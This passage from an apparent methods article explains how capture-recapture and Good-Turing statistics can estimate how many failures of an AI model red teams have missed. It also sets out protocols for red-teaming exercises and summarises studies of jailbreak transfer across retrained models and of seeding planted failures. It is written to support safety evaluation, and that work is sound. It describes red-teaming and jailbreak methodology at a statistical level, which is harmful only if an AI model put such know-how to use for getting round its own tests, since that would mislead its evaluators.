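An analyst who cannot defend any of these assumptions can still say that the total is probably at least a certain size. Chao's estimator, which uses singletons and doubletons, supports this reading for any spread of detectability. Let Σ mean a sum over all the failures in the model, found or not. With k equally good teams working independently, the expected counts satisfy

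- Σ(1 − p)ᵏ = f₀
- Σp(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ = f₁ / k
- Σp²(1 − p)ᵏ⁻² = 2f₂ / [k(k − 1)]

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum cannot exceed the product of the other two. Rearranging gives

f₀ ≥ [(k − 1) / k] × f₁² / (2f₂).

The two sides are equal when all failures are equally detectable. Otherwise, the right-hand side is too low. For the five lists it gives 21 missed failures, so we can conclude that the model has at least about 161 failures in total. This lower bound would still be correct if the real total were 200 or 1,200, or if there were a large blind spot.

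The lower bound applies to expected counts, so by chance a particular set of lists can put it above the true total. False findings are a bigger worry. If the table contained 20 spurious singletons, the bound would be 160 + 0.8 × 60² / 60, or 208, which is more than the 200 real failures. The bound is also too high when teams specialise, as with the cybersecurity experts and the doctors, for whom the same formula gives 408 when the true total is 200.

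Johndrow and colleagues instead object that a lower bound does not describe any definite population. In the example, a developer could not point to a specific group of 161 failures, and would not know how far the bound is below the total.

### Counting only the failures within reach

Johndrow and colleagues propose estimating the *observable population*, the cases whose chance of appearing on at least one list exceeds a chosen threshold. For red teams, this is the chance that at least one team in the exercise finds the failure. In the running example, that chance is 19 percent for a hard failure with two teams and 41 percent with five. At a threshold of 25 percent, the observable population is therefore 100 failures in the two-team exercise and all 200 in the five-team exercise.

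They justify leaving out the rest by calculating how badly an estimate of the full total can go wrong. Suppose an analyst somehow knew P, the exercise's exact chance of finding each failure on the lists, and added up 1 / P to get the total. The expected squared error would be

N × (E[1 / P] − 1).

For two teams in the running example, this gives a typical error of about 21. Adding the 1,000 extra failures at a detectability of 0.001 raises it to about 707, because the teams would find about two of them and each would add 500 to the estimate. If P were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected squared error would be infinite. Counting only failures with P above a threshold α keeps the expected squared error below the number of such failures times (1 / α − 1). With 200 such failures and a threshold of 5 percent, the typical error would be at most 62.

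Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off, since a low one covers more failures but leaves more of them outside the data. If a group makes up a share ε of all N failures and every member has a P above α, the chance of finding at least one of them is at least

1 − (1 − αε)ᴺ.

The analyst can use the number of failures found as a cautious value for N. If 140 failures were found and a group makes up a tenth of all failures, α has to be about 0.21 to give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one member of that group. In simulations by Johndrow and colleagues, their flexible model had a typical error of 797 when estimating the full total of 2,000. When it estimated only the observable population, the error was 201 at a threshold of 5 percent and 121 at 25 percent.

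A threshold helps much less when there are only two teams. The lists of 70 with an overlap of 37 are compatible with anything from 37 to about 1,370 failures above a threshold of 5 percent. The low figure is right if both teams always find the same 37 failures and the other 33 on each list come from a vast number that they almost never find. The high figure is right if most failures are only just above the threshold. With more teams, the number of failures found by three, four or five of them narrows these possibilities.

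### Varying the odds ratio

A *sensitivity analysis* replaces the single total with a range of totals, one for each value the analyst considers plausible for an assumed quantity. For two teams, that quantity is the odds ratio between their lists. The estimated number of missed failures is the odds ratio times 33 × 33 / 37, and the Lincoln-Petersen formula assumes an odds ratio of 1.

| Odds ratio | Failures not found | Total |
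|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 118 |
| 1 | 29 | 132 |
| 2 | 59 | 162 |
| 3.3 | 97 | 200 |
| 10 | 294 | 397 |

The true odds ratio in the example is 3.3, but the lists provide no evidence for that value over any other, so the range has to come from knowledge of how the teams worked. The odds ratio is probably above 1 for teams with similar methods and below 1 for teams with opposite specialities. It is about 0.26 for the cybersecurity experts and the doctors. Bell's estimate of 3.2 for one group in the 1990 census shows that the ratio can exceed 3 even within strata.

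Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues did this for Kosovo. Human Rights Watch, which compiled one of the two interview lists, had chosen where to work partly from reports of abuses, so a death on its list might also have been more likely to appear on the other. Raising the odds ratio from 1 to 1.4 increased the estimate from 9,691 to 12,942. The odds ratio would have to be about 2 to reach the 16,941 estimated under the original assumption, and they considered dependence that strong implausible.

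It may be easier to work backwards from the decision. Suppose the company would release the model if no more than 50 failures remained. In the example, the estimate reaches 50 when the odds ratio is 1.7, so the company only has to ask whether the ratio could be higher than that, and for two teams of ordinary red-teamers it surely could.

With more than three lists, the highest-order interaction is so hard to interpret that few people could suggest a sensible range for it. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy's method avoids part of this difficulty because it can use the odds ratio between two teams among the failures that the other teams missed. In the five-team example, varying this odds ratio from 0.5 to 2 gives totals from 151 to 183 failures. A total of 200 would require an odds ratio of about 2.8.

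### Whether there is a finite total

A range of totals still assumes that a finite total exists. Paina and colleagues have the best evidence that AI agents may keep finding new bugs with no visible end. They modelled repeated runs of their bug-finding agents as a *stable-beta process*, in which every possible finding has its own probability of appearing in a run. The model includes a core of findings with high probabilities and infinitely many others that are increasingly rare. One parameter, the discount σ, controls how quickly the rare findings accumulate. When σ is above zero, the number of distinct findings after r runs eventually grows in proportion to r raised to the power σ, without limit.

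They compared this process with two models of a finite pool, using the number of findings that appeared in exactly one run, exactly two, and so on. The table shows the chi-squared statistic, where lower values mean a better fit.

| Model | GPT-5.6 Luna, ten runs | Muse Spark 1.3, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Finite pool, equal detectability | 1.7 million | 22,197 |
| Finite pool, varying detectability | 402 | 318 |
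| Stable-beta process | 13 | 2 |

Only the stable-beta process passed a standard test of fit. The estimated discount was 0.29 for Luna and 0.26 for Muse Spark. Extending Luna's fitted curve beyond the ten runs gives about 275 new findings in the eleventh run and 55 in the hundredth. The total would exceed 16,000 after 100 runs and 34,000 after 1,000.

Paina and colleagues point out that a fixed body of code can contain only finitely many real bugs. The pool of findings can still be infinite because it includes false ones. If distinct findings keep accumulating forever, false ones must eventually make up nearly all of them. With 10,000 real bugs and 34,000 distinct findings, for example, at least 71 percent of the findings would be false. Ten runs also cannot distinguish an infinite supply from an extremely large finite one, because the two differ only in findings too rare to have appeared.

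The same probably applies to language models. A model that accepts inputs of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, and therefore a finite number of failures, but there may be far too many failures for the total to matter. A forecast for the eleventh run is more useful in one respect, because someone can check it by making the run.

Estimates based on overlap can fall far below the true total, even when that total is small and well defined. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), language models reviewed short Python programs written by another model. All the programs passed the tests that the reviewers could see, but 110 failed hidden tests and were therefore defective. One model reviewed the programs eight times and flagged 33 of the 110, 17 of them only once. If each review is treated as a separate tester, the first-order jackknife estimates 33 + 7/8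 × 17, or about 48 defective programs, and the equal-detectability estimator gives about 34.

Twenty readings by three models flagged 53 of the 110 defective programs, already more than either estimate, and left the other 57 unflagged. One model gave nearly the same verdict every time, so Dong suggests counting the twenty as about thirteen independent readings. Forty readings by six models left only 32 unflagged, so at least some of the 57 could be flagged. The twenty readings also flagged 36 percent of a sample of correct programs, so some of the defective ones were probably flagged for the wrong reason.

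Two language models later judged that, for 44 of the 57 programs whose defects all twenty readings missed, the specification did not determine what the program should have done in the cases it failed. One of the models was the agent that had run the study, and no human checked the judgements. If the models were right, no reviewer could have identified most of the missed defects by reading the specification more carefully. The models put 68 of the 110 programs in this category, including some that reviewers had flagged. Excluding all 68 would leave 42 programs, 13 of them missed by all twenty readings.

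## How should a red-teaming exercise be set up for the estimate to work?

Dong's reviewers may have missed many defects because the specification left the correct behaviour undefined. The organiser of a red-teaming exercise can avoid that problem by writing down what counts as a failure before anyone starts testing. How the organiser runs the exercise also determines whether most of the method's other assumptions hold, and an analyst can rarely correct for violations afterwards. A workable protocol has seven steps.

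1. Freeze one version of the system, including its hidden instructions, filters, tools and sampling settings, and give every team that version.
2. Write down the definition of a failure, the reproduction rule, the strata and the estimator, so that nobody can choose them to suit the results.
3. Give every team the whole scope. Teams can start wherever they like, but a team that may test only half of the product cannot overlap with anyone in the other half.
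4. Keep each team's findings from the other teams until all of them have reported, and ask the teams to mark any failure they learned about from a public source.
5. Log the hours, prompts and tools that each team used and the areas it searched.
6. Rerun every reported failure the same number of times and have a person check the results.
7. Remove the teams' names from the findings, then have someone outside the teams match them.

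The effort log shows whether a 0 in the detection table means a team looked and found nothing or never looked. For automated runs, Erdem recommends separating what the model did, such as refusing or giving up, from the provider's faults, such as overloaded servers. His control program did not retry overloaded requests, which made Claude look less successful than it was. An organiser can retry such runs and exclude any that still fail, instead of counting them as misses.

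Checking the findings matters most when attacks rarely succeed. *Agentic Security* estimates that the default scorers in most red-teaming programs flag about 90 percent of genuine successes, but also about 30 percent of harmless responses. If 5 percent of attempts succeed, only about 14 percent of flagged attempts are genuine successes.

The person who matches the findings should not know who made them. In doubtful cases, someone who expects two teams to agree may merge similar findings more readily when they come from different teams, which raises the overlap and lowers the estimate.

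If the findings can't be matched, a less precise method needs only the number of defects that each of two inspectors found in each of many similar items (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017, *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*). It estimates the number of defects per item by multiplying the inspectors' average counts and dividing by the covariance of the counts. In the paper's simulation, 100 items had an average of ten defects each, and the inspectors found 40 and 70 percent of them. The estimates had a standard deviation of 2.5. Matching the findings would reduce this to about 0.4. The method assumes that every item has the same expected number of defects. If some features of an AI product have far more failures than others, the covariance will be larger and the estimate too low.

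### Repairs between rounds

A company will usually want to fix a serious failure as soon as it hears about it. The simplest solution is to fix the public version and leave the frozen copy unchanged until the last team has finished.

Fixing failures in the copy being tested breaks closure, because the set of failures changes between the two teams' searches. Suppose the developer in the running example, which has 100 easy and 100 hard failures, fixes all 70 that team 1 found before team 2 begins. Team 2 then finds 24 of the 40 remaining easy failures and nine of the 90 remaining hard ones. The lists of 70 and 33 don't overlap, so Chapman's formula gives a total of 2,413 instead of the original 200.

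A *removal design* uses the fall in the number of findings instead of the overlap. If both teams find the same share p of the failures present, then n₁ = pN and n₂ = p(N − n₁), which gives

N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂).

In this example, the estimate is 70² / 37, or 132. This matches the estimate from when the two teams tested an unrepaired model, because the 37 failures missing from team 2's list are the ones it would have shared with team 1. The removal design therefore accounts for the repairs but has the same correlation bias.

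It also requires equal effort in both rounds. If team 2 had half as much time, it would find about 19 failures and the estimate would be 96, seven more than the two teams had found. If team 2 found as many failures as team 1, the formula would give no finite total.

Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, compare removal with *marking*, in which testers record every time they find a fault again. In their version of marking, a programmer still corrects the fault but leaves a counter in its place to record later visits. A company could block a reported attack and log any later attempt that would have succeeded. This would work if the company used a narrow filter, but probably not if it retrained the system, because retraining could remove related failures or add new ones. All the designs they compare assume that repairs add no faults and that all faults are equally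 detectable.

Lloyd and colleagues also consider *seeding*, which means planting known faults and counting how many of them the testers find. Their formulas give these standard errors for a program with 400 faults, with the same testing time for every design in a row:

| Share of faults found | Marking | Marking with 40 seeds | Removal | Removal with 40 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 66 | 56 | 248 | 89 |
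| 67% | 21 | 20 | 46 | 34 |

Marking is more precise in both rows. Lloyd and colleagues still prefer removal once testers find roughly two thirds of the faults, because they penalize every detection and marking produces many repeat detections. They also see no benefit from seeds at that point. Red teams that miss most of a model's failures are closer to the first row, where removal without seeds is nearly useless.

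### When the developer retrains the model

A company that retrains its model would like to keep using its old estimate of the total number of failures. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether it can. The study used 75 small language models from 25 collections of training text, with three pretraining runs per collection that differed only in their random seed. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, before a model learns to refuse harmful requests.) The researchers then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. Each of the resulting 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge program recorded how often it failed to refuse.

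| Difference between two models | Correlation between their non-refusal rates | Share of one model's reliable jailbreaks that were also reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the safety-training examples | 0.984 | 75% |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 61% |
| Pretraining run and training text | 0.779 | 59% |

A jailbreak counts as reliable if it worked at least nine times in ten. Changing the pretraining run made much more difference than changing the training text as well. The most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the most effective in 67 percent of pairs of models that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27 percent of pairs that shared only the training text.

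These results concern individual prompts, and two models could have the same number of distinct failures even if different prompts triggered them, so the low correlations do not prove that the total changes. But the overall rate of non-refusal also varied. The researchers estimated that the pretraining run accounted for about 32 percent of the variance between models and the order of safety training for 19 percent, though both figures are uncertain. The largest models had only 1 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and a real update usually changes the safety data as well as its order.

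It therefore seems reasonable to treat an old estimate of the total as a rough guide after a light update and to discard it after a new pretraining run. Chang and colleagues also suggest that a new run may need its own red-teaming.

The old list of failures is still useful, because the company can retest them on the new version. Suppose 80 of the 103 known failures still occur. A new team that has not seen the list finds 60 failures, including 40 of the 80. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate for the new version is 80 × 60 / 40, or 120. Failures that the retraining introduced cannot be on the old list, but this does not bias the estimate if the new team finds them as easily as it finds the old ones. The estimate still tends to be too low because both teams are more likely to find easy failures.

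### Whom to pair

Teams with different methods are less likely to share easy targets, but using models from different companies may not make their methods different enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Those judges were scoring text, not searching for failures, so the figure may not apply to red teams. Still, pairing an automated tool with a team of people working by hand is probably safer than pairing two automated tools.

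The estimate will be too high if the teams have different specialisms and so find mostly different failures. In the invented example with a team of cybersecurity experts and a team of doctors, the estimate was 408 when the true number was 200. The organiser can avoid this by putting half of the cybersecurity experts and half of the doctors in each team.

Suppose the specialists search independently, so that half of the cybersecurity team would miss an easy failure with probability √0.4 and half of the doctors would miss the same failure with probability √0.9. A mixed team then misses it with probability √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6, so detectability is 0.4 in both fields. Each mixed team finds 80 failures, they share 32, and the estimate is 80 × 80 / 32 = 200. The mixed teams give a better estimate and still find 128 distinct failures between them, as many as the specialist teams did.

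### Open competitions

In an open competition, a few entrants usually make most of the submissions. Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012), in *Getting It All from the Crowd*, studied how this affects estimates by paying people online one cent for each item they added to a list, such as the member countries of the United Nations. They call the most prolific contributors "streakers". A streaker rarely gives the same answer twice and quickly adds many items that nobody else has named yet. These items inflate an estimate based on singletons, because many singletons normally indicate that many items remain unseen. In some runs, the estimated number of countries rose well above the true number of 192 before falling back.

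The same thing can happen with red teams. Suppose a model has 200 equally detectable failures. One entrant finds each failure with probability 0.5, and nine others each find it with probability 0.05. Together they find about 137 failures, including 93 singletons and 36 doubletons. Chao's estimator with the correction for the number of testers gives 244.

Trushkowsky and colleagues reduce the streakers' influence by capping their singletons at the average for the ten most prolific contributors, but they never discard more than 40 percent of anyone's singletons. In the example, the leading entrant has 63 singletons and would keep 38. If the analyst applies the cap only when estimating the missing failures, the total is 194. Without the 40 percent limit, it would be 156, so the result depends heavily on a rule with no firm justification.

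Another solution is to combine the nine minor entrants into one tester. Together they found 74 distinct failures, the leading entrant found 100, and 37 were on both lists. The Lincoln-Petersen formula, which allows testers to differ in skill, gives an estimated total of 100 × 74 / 37 = 200 failures. It does not correct for some failures being easier to find than others.

The competition's organiser should hide all submissions until the closing date and pay for every valid failure, including those someone else has already reported. Paying only for the first report would discourage entrants from submitting the duplicates that the estimate needs.

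Some lists are too long for their total to be estimated this way. When Trushkowsky and colleagues asked for ice cream flavours, many flavours were still named only once, and the estimate never settled. In such cases, they recommend predicting how many new items a little more spending would bring. Organisers could write the same fallback into a red-teaming protocol in advance, so that nobody feels obliged to publish a total from unsuitable data.

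### Planting known failures

The developer can also check the estimate without relying on the overlap between teams, by planting failures in the frozen copy, which is called seeding. Suppose the developer plants 20 failures, and a team finds 12 of them, or 60 percent, along with 70 real ones. If the team found the same share of the real failures, there are 70 / 0.6, or about 117, real failures.

This estimate is right only if the seeds are as hard to find as the real failures. In the running example, the team would be expected to find 12 of 20 seeds if all of them were easy. In a representative set, with ten easy seeds and ten hard ones, it would be expected to find six of the easy seeds and one of the hard ones. That is seven of 20, or 35 percent, which gives the correct total of 200.

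A developer would struggle to choose a representative set of seeds without knowing what the undiscovered failures are like. Failures repaired in an earlier version are convenient seeds, but they are likely to be too easy to find because someone has already found them. Lloyd and colleagues note that seeds need not match real failures exactly if the ratio between their detection rates is known. If the seeds were twice as easy to find, a team that found 12 of 20 seeds would have found an estimated 30 percent of the real failures, and the estimated total would be 233. But nobody is likely to know this ratio for a new AI model.

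With so few seeds, chance also makes the estimate imprecise. The 95 percent interval for a rate based on 12 successes out of 20 is 36 to 81 percent, so the total could be from 87 to 194 even if the seeds were perfectly representative.

Seeds may be more useful for finding blind spots than for estimating the total number of failures. The developer could plant five failures that appear only after 40 messages, or only in Welsh. If no team finds any of them, the estimate probably leaves out most real failures of that kind. The teams must not know which failures are seeds, and the analyst should remove the seeds before calculating the overlap.

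### A random sample of places

The Lincoln-Petersen formula works even if only one of the two lists gives every failure the same chance of inclusion. Epidemiologists can create such a list by drawing a random sample, which they call an *anchor stream*. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles et al., 2022) proposes adding one to voluntary disease testing in places such as schools and retirement communities. People who volunteer for a test may be very unrepresentative, but this does not bias the estimated total because researchers draw the random sample without regard to who volunteered.

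Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, apply the design to breast cancer patients in Atlanta. One list consisted of existing reports that a patient's cancer had returned. For the other, staff reviewed the medical records of 200 patients chosen at random from the registry. The organiser of such a study knows the share of the population in the sample, which allows a simpler and more precise estimate than Lincoln-Petersen:

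total = cases on the existing list + (new cases in the sample / share sampled).

For an AI system, the registry would have to be a list of places where failures can occur. Suppose an assistant has 500 combinations of a tool and a source of content, and each failure belongs to exactly one combination. The two red teams in the running example have found 103 of the 200 failures. The organiser picks 100 of the combinations at random and has experts search each one exhaustively. They should find about a fifth of the 97 failures the teams missed, or 19.4. The estimated total is 103 + 19.4 / 0.2 = 200, with a standard error of about 20. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives the same total with a standard error of about 25.

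The hard part is searching each sampled place exhaustively. Doerfler and colleagues assume that the records show every patient's status correctly. If the experts found all the easy failures in the sampled places but only half of the hard ones, their estimate would fall to about 160, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate to 165. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) corrects for imperfect tests using error rates from the test kit's manufacturer, but red teams have no manufacturer-supplied error rates.

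The design also needs a complete list of places. Listing combinations of tools and content sources is realistic for an agent with a fixed set of tools, but nobody can list all the conversations people might have with a general chatbot.

Random prompts are unsuitable for estimating the number of failures because they don't give each failure an equal chance of being found. Among 10,000 random prompts, a failure that occurs once in 100 prompts is almost certain to appear, while one that occurs once in a million has a 1 percent chance. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) uses this kind of sampling, which suits an estimate of how often users will meet undiscovered defects because defects that affect more users' encounters are more likely to appear.

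### How much overlap to plan for

Before hiring teams, the organiser can work out roughly how precise the estimate will be. If two teams each find any given failure with probability p, the standard error of the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is about √N × (1 − p) / p, where N is the true number of failures. The table gives the results for 200 equally detectable failures, using the corresponding formula for three and five teams.

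| Detectability | Expected overlap of two teams | Standard error, two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 127 | 72 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 33 | 18 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 14 | 7 | 3 |

With two teams and a detectability of 0.1, the estimate is nearly useless. The standard error is more than half the true total, and the teams have a 13 percent chance of finding no failures in common. The formula is only a rough approximation when the overlap is this small.

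The organiser does not know N or p in advance, but can aim for a target overlap. The standard error, as a share of the total, is about (1 − p) / √m, where m is the overlap. An overlap of 25 therefore keeps it below 20 percent, and an overlap of 100 below 10 percent, whatever the total. A short pilot with two teams can show whether the full exercise is likely to produce enough overlap.

These figures account for chance error but not correlation bias. Once the overlap is large enough, the organiser should probably spend any remaining money on better strata or, if the system allows one, an anchor sample.

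If the overlap is too small, adding teams helps slightly more than searching longer. Doubling two teams' search time would raise a detectability of 0.1 to 0.19 and reduce the standard error from 127 to 60. Adding two more teams for the original length of time would take the same total number of hours and reduce the standard error to 50. With four teams, the analyst can also check whether the numbers of failures found by exactly one team and by exactly two are consistent with equal detectability, which is impossible with two teams.

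## What does an estimated total say about risk?

The harm that undiscovered failures will do depends on how often each one occurs in use and how bad the result is, so a company can't work it out from their estimated number alone. Suppose model A has 90 undiscovered failures, each occurring once in ten million uses, and model B has only one, occurring once in a thousand. Over ten million uses, model A would fail in these ways about 90 times and model B about 10,000 times. Model B is riskier unless model A's failures are on average more than 111 times as harmful. Harm can differ that much, for example between giving a user the wrong drug dose, which can kill them, and giving them the wrong opening time for a shop, which wastes a trip.

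The expected harm is the number of uses multiplied by the sum, over all failures, of each failure's frequency times its severity. Capture-recapture estimates only the number of failures, not their frequency or severity.

How easily testers find a failure is a poor guide to how often customers will encounter it, because testers and customers do different things. In the invented shop, every red-teamer asks for the hidden instructions, but hardly any customer does. An impatient customer can trigger the double refund just by sending the same email twice.

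When failures that are easier to detect do occur more often, correlation bias distorts the count more than the risk. The two teams in the running example missed 16 easy failures and 81 hard ones. If each easy failure occurs once in 10,000 uses and each hard one once in ten million, the 16 easy ones account for 99.5 percent of the remaining occurrences. The estimate of 29 missed failures is far too low, but most of the failures it omits would hardly ever occur. The omission still matters if the rare failures are the severe ones.

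### Totals by severity

An obvious improvement is to estimate a separate total for each level of severity. Suppose the 200 failures in the example consist of 120 minor, 70 moderate and ten severe ones. All ten severe failures are hard to find, because the developer worked hardest on preventing that kind. A typical result would be:

| Severity | Found by each team | Found by both | Distinct failures found | Chapman's estimate | True total |
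|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 52 | 29 | 75 | 93 | 120 |
| Moderate | 17 | 8 | 26 | 35 | 70 |
| Severe | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The estimates add up to 131, so dividing the failures by severity did not reduce the correlation bias. The minor and moderate groups still mix failures that are easy to find with ones that are hard to find.

The company cares most about the severe row, but its estimate is too unreliable to use. There is a 90 percent chance that the teams share none of the ten severe failures. The usual 95 percent interval around the estimate of 3 runs from 0.2 to 5.8, which excludes the true total and includes totals below the two failures already found. Five teams would find about four of the ten, but there is a 47 percent chance that none would be found by exactly two teams, and Chao's formula needs such failures. Severe failures are usually few, so the teams' findings would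 overlap enough only if the teams found nearly all of them.

For minor and moderate failures, a report can therefore give the number found, the overlap and the estimate, described as a probable lower bound. For severe failures, it should describe each one found, record how much effort went into looking for more, and state that the overlap is too small for an estimate. If the report printed the calculated total of 3, readers might conclude that one severe failure is left.

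### The chance that the next test finds something new

A company deciding whether to continue testing can estimate the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next test reveals a failure not seen before. It may not need to estimate the total number of failures.

Suppose a program draws prompts independently from a fixed source, and each prompt triggers at most one failure. Let pᵢ be the chance that a prompt triggers failure i. Failure i is a new discovery on prompt n + 1 if that prompt triggers it and the first n did not, which has probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected discovery probability is the sum over all failures:

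Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

Now treat each prompt as a tester, so that a singleton is a failure that exactly one prompt triggered. The expected number of singletons after n prompts is Σ npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is the expected discovery probability one prompt earlier. After thousands of prompts the difference is negligible, so we can estimate the discovery probability by f₁ / n, the number of singletons divided by the number of prompts. This is the Good-Turing estimator. I. J. Good credited it to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes, as Böhme recounts in *STADS* (2018).

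Suppose 20,000 prompts reveal 60 distinct failures, 24 of them only once. The estimated probability that the next prompt reveals a new failure is 24 / 20,000, or 0.12 percent, which is about one new failure per 833 prompts. If running and checking a prompt costs 50 cents, the next new failure will cost about $417 to find. Discoveries become rarer as testing continues, so another 10,000 prompts should reveal at most about 12 new failures. The company can compare the $417 with the value of finding another failure, even if the total number of failures isn't finite.

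The derivation allows every failure to have a different probability, so these differences do not bias the result. The same reasoning works for whole teams if they are equally good. The five teams in the running example produced 40 singletons, which suggests that a sixth team would find about 40 / 5, or eight, new failures. The true expected number is 6.5, so this estimate is much closer to the truth than most of the estimates of the total from the same table.

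Many failures can remain even when the discovery probability is low. That probability is nine in a million whether there are ninety remaining failures that each occur once in ten million prompts or nine million that each occur once in a trillion.

### From species to software

Böhme brought these methods from ecology to fuzzing. In his framework, called STADS (software testing and analysis as discovery of species), each generated input is an animal, and its species is, for example, the path the input takes through the program's code. He ran the fuzzer AFL on a library that processes JPEG images.

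| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated discovery probability | 7 in a million | 8 in ten million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The estimates favour continuing after 12 hours and stopping after 24. Someone who looked only at the last row would have chosen the opposite.

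The fuzzer had not crashed the program, so an input that did would count as a new species. The probability of discovering a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a detectable bug. Böhme calls that chance the residual risk. It covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and the theory assumes that the fuzzer does not change how it generates them.

AFL does change as it runs, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Ten minutes into the run on the JPEG library, it had covered 70.5 percent of the code. Böhme extrapolated that it would reach 71.7 percent five minutes later, but it reached 83.3 percent. Most of his other forecasts were within about one percentage point, so the method can be accurate for hours and still fail to predict when a search will suddenly reach a lot of new code.

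### Several discoveries at once

When a single test can reveal several things, f₁ / n is the expected number of discoveries per test rather than a probability, so it can exceed one. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which a program's first run covers 23 pieces of code. All 23 are singletons and n is 1, so the Good-Turing "probability" is 23.

The chance that the next test reveals any new failure is roughly the number of tests that contain at least one singleton (a failure seen only once) divided by the total number of tests. Suppose 1,000 long conversations with a chatbot produce 30 singletons, 20 of them from just two conversations and the other 10 from ten more. The Good-Turing figure is 30 / 1,000, or 3 percent, but the chance that the next conversation reveals anything new is about 12 / 1,000, or 1.2 percent.

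On eight programs, the new estimator's error was typically about a fifth of Good-Turing's. The difference matters most to someone waiting for the estimate to fall below a limit. In tests of SQLite, a database program, the real discovery probability fell to one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The new estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes, and the Good-Turing estimate reached it after almost six hours.

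Most new code contains no bug, so even the better estimate greatly exaggerates the chance of finding one. In four programs with real bugs, its average error was between 38 and 348 times the true chance, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for Good-Turing. Overestimating is cautious, but it could lead a company to keep testing long after testing has stopped being worthwhile. Counting failures directly, as in the example with 20,000 prompts, avoids that exaggeration when there are enough failures to count.

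### The same statistics on language models

Researchers have used singletons to estimate what language models know and how uncertain they are. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, KnowSum, in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They asked models up to 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against reference sources, and estimated how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189).

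Li and colleagues tested their forecasts on answers they had held back and found them accurate for up to three times as many answers as the forecasts were based on. Nobody has checked their extrapolation to 100 times as many, and some of its results are impossible. For one Mistral model, the estimate is 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. A red team that extrapolates from a month of testing to years of public use would be taking a similar risk.

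*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to one question could have. It starts with the formula kn / (n − f₁), where k is the number of meanings seen in n answers and f₁ is the number of meanings seen only once. If ten answers have four meanings, two of which appear once, the estimate is 40 / 8, or five. The formula divides by zero when every answer has a different meaning, so the paper combines it with a measure of how far the answers imply one another.

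A high estimate was a good warning that an answer was wrong. Across five models and four sets of questions, the combined estimate did as well as or better than most more complicated methods. The largest model had only 12 billion parameters, and McCabe and colleagues note that a model can be confidently wrong. Red-teamers could use the estimate to choose which prompts to rerun, but it would miss a failure that occurs every time.

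With so few answers, chance has a large effect on f₁. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, call such estimates fragile and adjust them towards 50 percent, more strongly when singletons dominate the sample. In their example of fifteen answers about oil producers, three meanings appeared once, so Good-Turing gives a 20 percent chance that the next answer has a new meaning. Their correction raises this to 20.4 percent. They set the true value at 21 percent.

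In simulated data, the correction only matched Good-Turing at estimating this probability, though it did better on a large collection of English words. With the settings that Vipulanandan and colleagues used, it would raise the 0.12 percent in the red-teaming example to at most 0.14 percent, a change small enough for a company to ignore.

### What a clean test is worth

If no prompt triggers a failure, there are no singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero, which is plainly too confident. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* offers two better ways to read this result.

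The first is an upper limit on the harm rate. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful output, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate for prompts of that kind is below 0.57 percent. Even if the prompts were typical of real use, that limit would allow 57,000 harmful outputs in ten million uses.

The second compares a harm rate with a rate half as high, as in the earlier example of 520 clean prompts. A clean test multiplies the odds that the higher rate is correct by the factor in the table.

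| Harm rates compared | Factor from 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for a factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 46,049 |

The same test gives strong evidence about common harms and almost none about rare ones. How much evidence a company needs depends on how bad it considers each mistake. Suppose it starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The test must then multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.01. If an unsafe model causes harm on 0.1 percent of prompts and a safe one on 0.05 percent, that takes 9,204 prompts with no harmful response.

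These figures assume that the prompts are independent and resemble the ones people will send. The paper found that two well-known sets of harmful test prompts differed considerably from about 9,000 real user queries. Real attackers may send prompts more like the test prompts, but the paper had no real attacks to compare.

### Attackers do not sample at random

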